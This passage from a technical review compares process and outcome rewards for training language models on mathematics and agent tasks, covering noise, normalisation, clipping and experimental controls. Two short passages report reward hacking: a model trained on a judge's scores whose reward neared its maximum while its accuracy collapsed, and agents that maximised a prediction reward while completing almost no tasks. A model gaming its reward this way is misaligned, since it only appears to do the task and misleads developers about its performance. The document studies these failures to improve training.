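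Delta thus combines a very strong prover with a very small weight, which may be one reason it gained so little. The small weight may also have kept it stable, because before the subtraction Delta rewards the level of the prover's value, and rewarding that level failed with Gemma.

### Four explanations of a gain

A gain over outcome-only reward can come from less noise, from a changed training signal that helps exploration, from information in extra rollouts or a second model, or from better tuning.

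VinePPO is the best evidence that the gains come from less noise, because it leaves the expected gradient unchanged and uses the same settings as the PPO run. A short calculation shows how large this effect can be. Let p be the chance of success from the problem alone. If every step gets credit R − p, the mean squared credit is p(1 − p) per step, or T·p(1 − p) over a solution of T steps. The exact advantages of the steps add up to R − p and are uncorrelated, so their mean squares add up to p(1 − p). By this measure, crediting each step with its exact advantage is T times less noisy.

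Return-to-go credit with an exact potential, R − V(sₜ), removes much less noise, roughly half if the outcome becomes clear at an even pace over the solution. This may be why VinePPO helped while the two methods that meet the shaping condition gained little.

To isolate the effect of noise, the outcome-only run should generate as much text as the step-reward run and train on all of it. VinePPO comes close to this by comparing the methods at equal time, but its PPO run did not use larger groups of solutions.

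Process advantage verifiers are the best case for a changed signal. They helped Gemma 2B solve problems that it had failed in 256 attempts, and a 2B prover improved a 9B policy. But own-step credit also reduces noise, so the comparison with outcome-only training mixes the two effects. Four runs with the same reward scale could separate them:

| Potential | Return-to-go credit | Own-step credit |
|---|---|---|
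| Value under the model in training | Better baseline | Less noise, same direction |
| Value under a prover | Baseline of uncertain quality | Less noise, changed direction |

The cause is probably noise if both own-step runs gain equally, and the changed direction if only the run with the prover gains. The closest existing comparison is between SHAPE and MRT, since both use the model's immediate answers. SHAPE was 2.3 to 3.3 points more accurate in Ai and colleagues' experiments, but it also has a length penalty and distributes credit unevenly over tokens.

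*ScalePRM* supports the third explanation, extra information. A model trained on the judgements of a process judge that wrote out its reasoning averaged 41.1% on three mathematics test sets, while one trained on the true outcome averaged 38%. A model trained with a judge that scored steps without writing out its reasoning averaged only 34.0%. Both judges scored steps, so the gain depended on what the judge could work out rather than on step scoring itself.

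Gains over outcome-only reward do not always require extra information. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* redistributes a solution's credit over its tokens without changing the total. One version finds the important tokens with a single backward pass through the model and still outperforms GRPO. PRIME's best reward model also started as a copy of the policy and was trained only on the policy's own solutions. To test whether extra information explains a gain, a trainer could give the outcome-only run the same additional completions as the step-reward run and fine-tune the model on the correct ones.

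Of the other possible explanations for these gains, tuning is the hardest to rule out. Pan and colleagues warn that the choice of algorithm, data, value estimation and decoding all confound the effect of a reward. Setlur and colleagues tuned α for their progress rewards, and Kazemnejad and colleagues used a much larger KL coefficient for GRPO than for VinePPO. A fair comparison would give both methods the same number of trial runs and also vary the scale of the outcome reward.

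Another control is to shuffle the potentials, giving each solution those of another solution to the same problem. This keeps the size and spread of the rewards but breaks their link to the steps being rewarded. If the gain remains, the estimates for those steps did not cause it.

In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) trained language-model agents on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and added an auxiliary loss for predicting the next observation. In one set of runs, agents trained on the true observations succeeded 68.6% of the time, while those trained on shuffled or random targets averaged 78.8%. A run with the same computation but no targets reached 48.6%. The extra updates helped, but using accurate targets added no benefit. The experiment tested an auxiliary loss rather than a progress reward, and each figure comes from few runs.

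### Normalisation

GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the objective even without progress rewards. For a problem that the model solves with probability p, the standard deviation of R is √(p(1 − p)), so with large groups the expected update is

∇p / √(p(1 − p)) = ∇(2 arcsin √p).

GRPO therefore maximises an arcsine of the success rate instead of the success rate itself, as *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) also finds. This gives a problem with a 1% success rate five times the weight of one with a 50% rate. The best policies stay the same if the model can improve on every problem independently, but they may change if it has to do worse on some problems to do better on others.

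With binary rewards and small groups, this effect is mild. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) calculates that in groups of eight the divisor varies by a factor of at most 1.51, excluding groups where all rewards are equal. Ge, Liang and Yin (2026) argue in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* that the division acts as an adaptive step size, which speeds up convergence when the spread of rewards differs between problems. In their experiments with 7B models, the normalisation schemes were statistically indistinguishable.

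Process rewards make dividing by a group's standard deviation riskier, because they can be the only source of differences between its solutions. Suppose a group consists of two wrong solutions with learned final scores of 0.80 and 0.82, and process rewards are weighted by α = 0.01. The totals differ by only 0.0002, but normalisation turns them into credits of −1 and +1. A smaller positive α would give the same credits. If the terminal potential is zero or the true outcome, normalising whole-solution totals cannot create such a gap, because all wrong solutions to a problem have the same total.

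Normalising individual steps removes that protection. Wang also rewarded agents for improving the accuracy of their predictions, using differences that summed to at most 0.1 per episode, compared with 10 for completing the task. The trainer pooled all steps in a group before dividing by their standard deviation. Eleven such runs collapsed, and on ALFWorld the agents ended up in states where they predicted almost perfectly but completed almost no tasks. Success rates were 1%, 0% and 1% with prediction-reward coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. Removing only the division brought the success rate back to that of training without the prediction reward, but no higher.

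*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports a similar contrast outside agent tasks. Removing the division improved results with dense, noisy rewards from a learned model but made little difference with binary rewards for mathematics.

### Pooling process and outcome rewards

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Process Advantage Signal Shaping* (PASS), report consistent gains over GRPO in mathematics and in questions that require combining several facts. They normalise the process, outcome and format rewards separately, because adding process and outcome rewards before normalising lets each affect the scale of the other. They also group text with similar process values into chunks that share credit, and they average later rewards instead of summing them to prevent models from writing too much or too little.

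Averaging over steps suits raw step scores, because their sum grows with length. It would introduce a new bias for exact progress rewards, whose sum doesn't depend on the number of steps. From a prefix with value 0.4, the later rewards sum to 0.6 if the solution succeeds and −0.4 if it fails. The average reward for a success is therefore 0.3 if two steps remain and 0.1 if six remain. For a failure, it is −0.2 over two steps and about −0.07 over six, so the model would get a higher reward by making its failures longer.

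*PAPO* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested separate normalisation directly. A language model with access to a reference solution scored the reasoning in each solution 0, 0.5 or 1. With R alone, Qwen2.5-7B reached 46.3% on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. Multiplying R by the reasoning score and normalising the product raised this only to 46.7%. Normalising R over the whole group and the reasoning score over correct solutions only, then adding the two, raised it to 51.3%.

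The gain must come from groups with both correct and wrong solutions, because the product and separate normalisation give identical credit when every solution is correct. In a group with two correct solutions scored 1 and 0.5 and two wrong ones, the product gives credits of 1.5, 0.3, −0.9 and −0.9. Separate normalisation gives 2, 0, −1 and −1, so the difference in quality between the correct solutions has a larger effect on their credit.

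This score can count for too much. Suppose a group of 16 solutions has eight correct ones, of which seven score 1 and one scores 0.5. The one scoring 0.5 gets a credit of about −1.65, while the wrong solutions get −1. Training would then discourage a correct solution with minor flaws more strongly than a wrong one.

*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) introduces PROGRS, which adds a process score after normalising the outcome reward. PROGRS averages a process reward model's (PRM's) estimates of success over a solution and lowers the score if the estimates fluctuate. For wrong solutions, it then subtracts the mean score of all wrong solutions in the group. PROGRS therefore rewards how high the estimates are rather than how much they change. The policy was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and the PRM had 7 billion parameters.

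| Training | MATH-500 (%) | Average over six test sets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only, 8 solutions per problem | 68.4 | 30.7 |
| Outcome only, 16 solutions per problem | 69.7 | 31.5 |
| PROGRS, 8 solutions per problem | 74.9 | 35.6 |
| PROGRS without subtracting μ | 67.8 | 32.2 |
| PROGRS without the fluctuation penalty | 71.8 | 32.5 |

Rezaei Ravari and colleagues argue that subtracting μ reduces noise without changing the expected gradient, because ∇ log π averages to zero. That is true over all solutions, but μ is subtracted only for wrong ones. The average of (1 − R)∇ log π is the gradient of the probability of a wrong answer, −∇p. With weight λ on the process score, subtracting μ therefore adds about λμ∇p to the expected gradient, as a larger outcome reward would. Part of the gain may come from this stronger emphasis on correct answers. A run with a larger outcome reward and no subtraction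 could test that.

The gain also depended on policy size. With a 7B policy, PROGRS averaged 42.1% over the six sets, while the better outcome-only run averaged 42.6%. This fits the explanation that the smaller policy benefited from a larger model's knowledge. The comparison leaves out most of the compute used to run the PRM.

### Clipping

PPO and GRPO limit how much an update can increase a step's probability. Once a step reaches that limit, they ignore positive credit for it but still apply negative credit, so subtracting a baseline can change the update. Suppose a step at the limit leads to success 20% of the time. If its credit is the outcome reward R, successes earn 1, which the trainer ignores, and failures earn 0, so the step's probability gets no further push. If its credit is R − 0.2, the trainer still ignores successes, but failures earn −0.2 and push the probability back down.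 Without the limit, both credits would give the same expected gradient.

Some training methods also clip the added reward. *Semantic-Space Exploration and Exploitation in RLVR for LLM Reasoning* (2025) adds a bonus that is never negative and never exceeds a fixed fraction of the original credit. This prevents the bonus from changing the credit's sign. However, shaping requires later negative terms to cancel earlier positive ones, which cannot happen when the bonus is never negative.

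### The case for outcome rewards alone

DeepSeek trained its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 (2025) with GRPO and binary rewards for correct answers. Its researchers found that process reward models (PRMs) were good at choosing among several responses. But according to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), they concluded that PRMs did not help large-scale reinforcement learning enough to justify the extra computation, and that a neural reward model is prone to reward hacking.

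Later experiments support the concern about reward hacking. When Tan and colleagues trained only on their judge's scores, accuracy on OlympiadBench first rose to 44.0%. Solutions then grew longer, and after step 600 accuracy fell from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 steps while the reward approached its maximum. Rollouts with checked answers avoid this problem, but they require more computation, especially for solutions as long as DeepSeek-R1's.

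A comparison from September 2026 shows that a PRM may add little to a strong outcome-only run. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (RSP), Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave every method the same starting policy, data and optimisation budget. They used PRM scores only when all sampled solutions to a problem were wrong, and credited each step with its own score. Their PRM estimates how likely each step is to break a valid argument or repair a faulty one. An outcome-supervised value model (OVM) instead learns the chance that a prefix will lead to a correct answer.

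| Training signal | AIME (%) | Average of five other sets (%) | Average of all six (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 23.3 | 66.3 | 59.2 |
| Outcome only (GRPO) | 23.3 | 70.9 | 63.0 |
| + PRM trained on human labels | 16.7 | 67.4 | 59.0 |
| + OVM | 31.1 | 69.2 | 62.9 |
| + Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 31.1 | 69.7 | 63.3 |
| + RSP | 38.9 | 70.7 | 65.4 |

Gan and colleagues tested seven PRMs, and only RSP clearly improved the overall average. Its entire gain came from AIME. On the other five test sets combined, none of the PRMs matched GRPO. Setting the repair probability to zero lowered RSP's overall average to 63.2%, so part of its advantage came from accounting for the chance that a model recovers from an error. These runs rewarded the level of each step's score rather than the change from the previous step, and the OVM, whose scores are closest to values, did no better than GRPO overall.

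### Hard problems and long solutions

Supporters of process rewards reply that outcome rewards are weakest on hard problems. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of eight attempts will all fail 92% of the time, which gives GRPO no training signal. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) addresses this by rewarding the part of a solution before its first error. The method improved single-attempt accuracy and the chance of solving a problem in several attempts.

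If gains came mainly from hard problems, they should be largest on AIME. The table compares four methods with their outcome-only baselines.

| Method and policy | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRIME, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +5.0 | +4.9 | 0.0 |
| PAPO, Qwen2.5-7B | +2.1 | +5.0 | +5.0 (2024), +2.3 (2025) |
| PROGRS, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | +6.5 | +3.7 | +3.3 (2024), −1.7 (2025) |
| RSP | +0.2 | +0.6 | +15.6 |

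Only RSP fits the prediction well, and it used process scores only on problems where every attempt had failed. AIME sets also have only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points.

On problems that a model almost never solves, its own success probabilities are too close to zero to guide it, so guidance has to come from another policy's success probabilities or from a second model's knowledge. Gains on the hardest problems would therefore support the explanations based on a changed signal or extra information, but not the one based on noise.

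In long solutions to problems of moderate difficulty, giving every step equal credit for the outcome adds more noise, because the noise grows with the number of steps. Crediting each step with only its own exact change in success probability would remove more of this noise the longer the solution is. Estimated changes don't scale as well, because each one has its own sampling error. With K rollouts per prefix, if the outcome stays uncertain until late, the noise reduction levels off at a factor of about K/2. With nine rollouts, that is about 4.5, whether the solution has 20 steps or 2,000.

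*Incentivizing In-depth Reasoning over Long Contexts with Process Advantage Shaping* (Peng, Shen and colleagues) describes another weakness of outcome rewards on long inputs. Models often fail only at the last step, but the outcome reward penalises every step equally.

Comparisons between studies do not show that gains grow with solution length. Process advantage verifiers gained six to seven points with solutions of at most 512 tokens, while SHAPE and SPAE gained 0.1 to 3.8 points with solutions of several thousand. But process advantage verifiers were tested on Gemma models, which were much weaker and so had more room to improve. *Attention as a Compass* (2025) notes that earlier methods based on rollouts mostly used models that do not write long chains of reasoning. To separate the effect of length from that of difficulty, researchers would have to group the gains from a single experiment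 by solution length and by the model's initial success rate.
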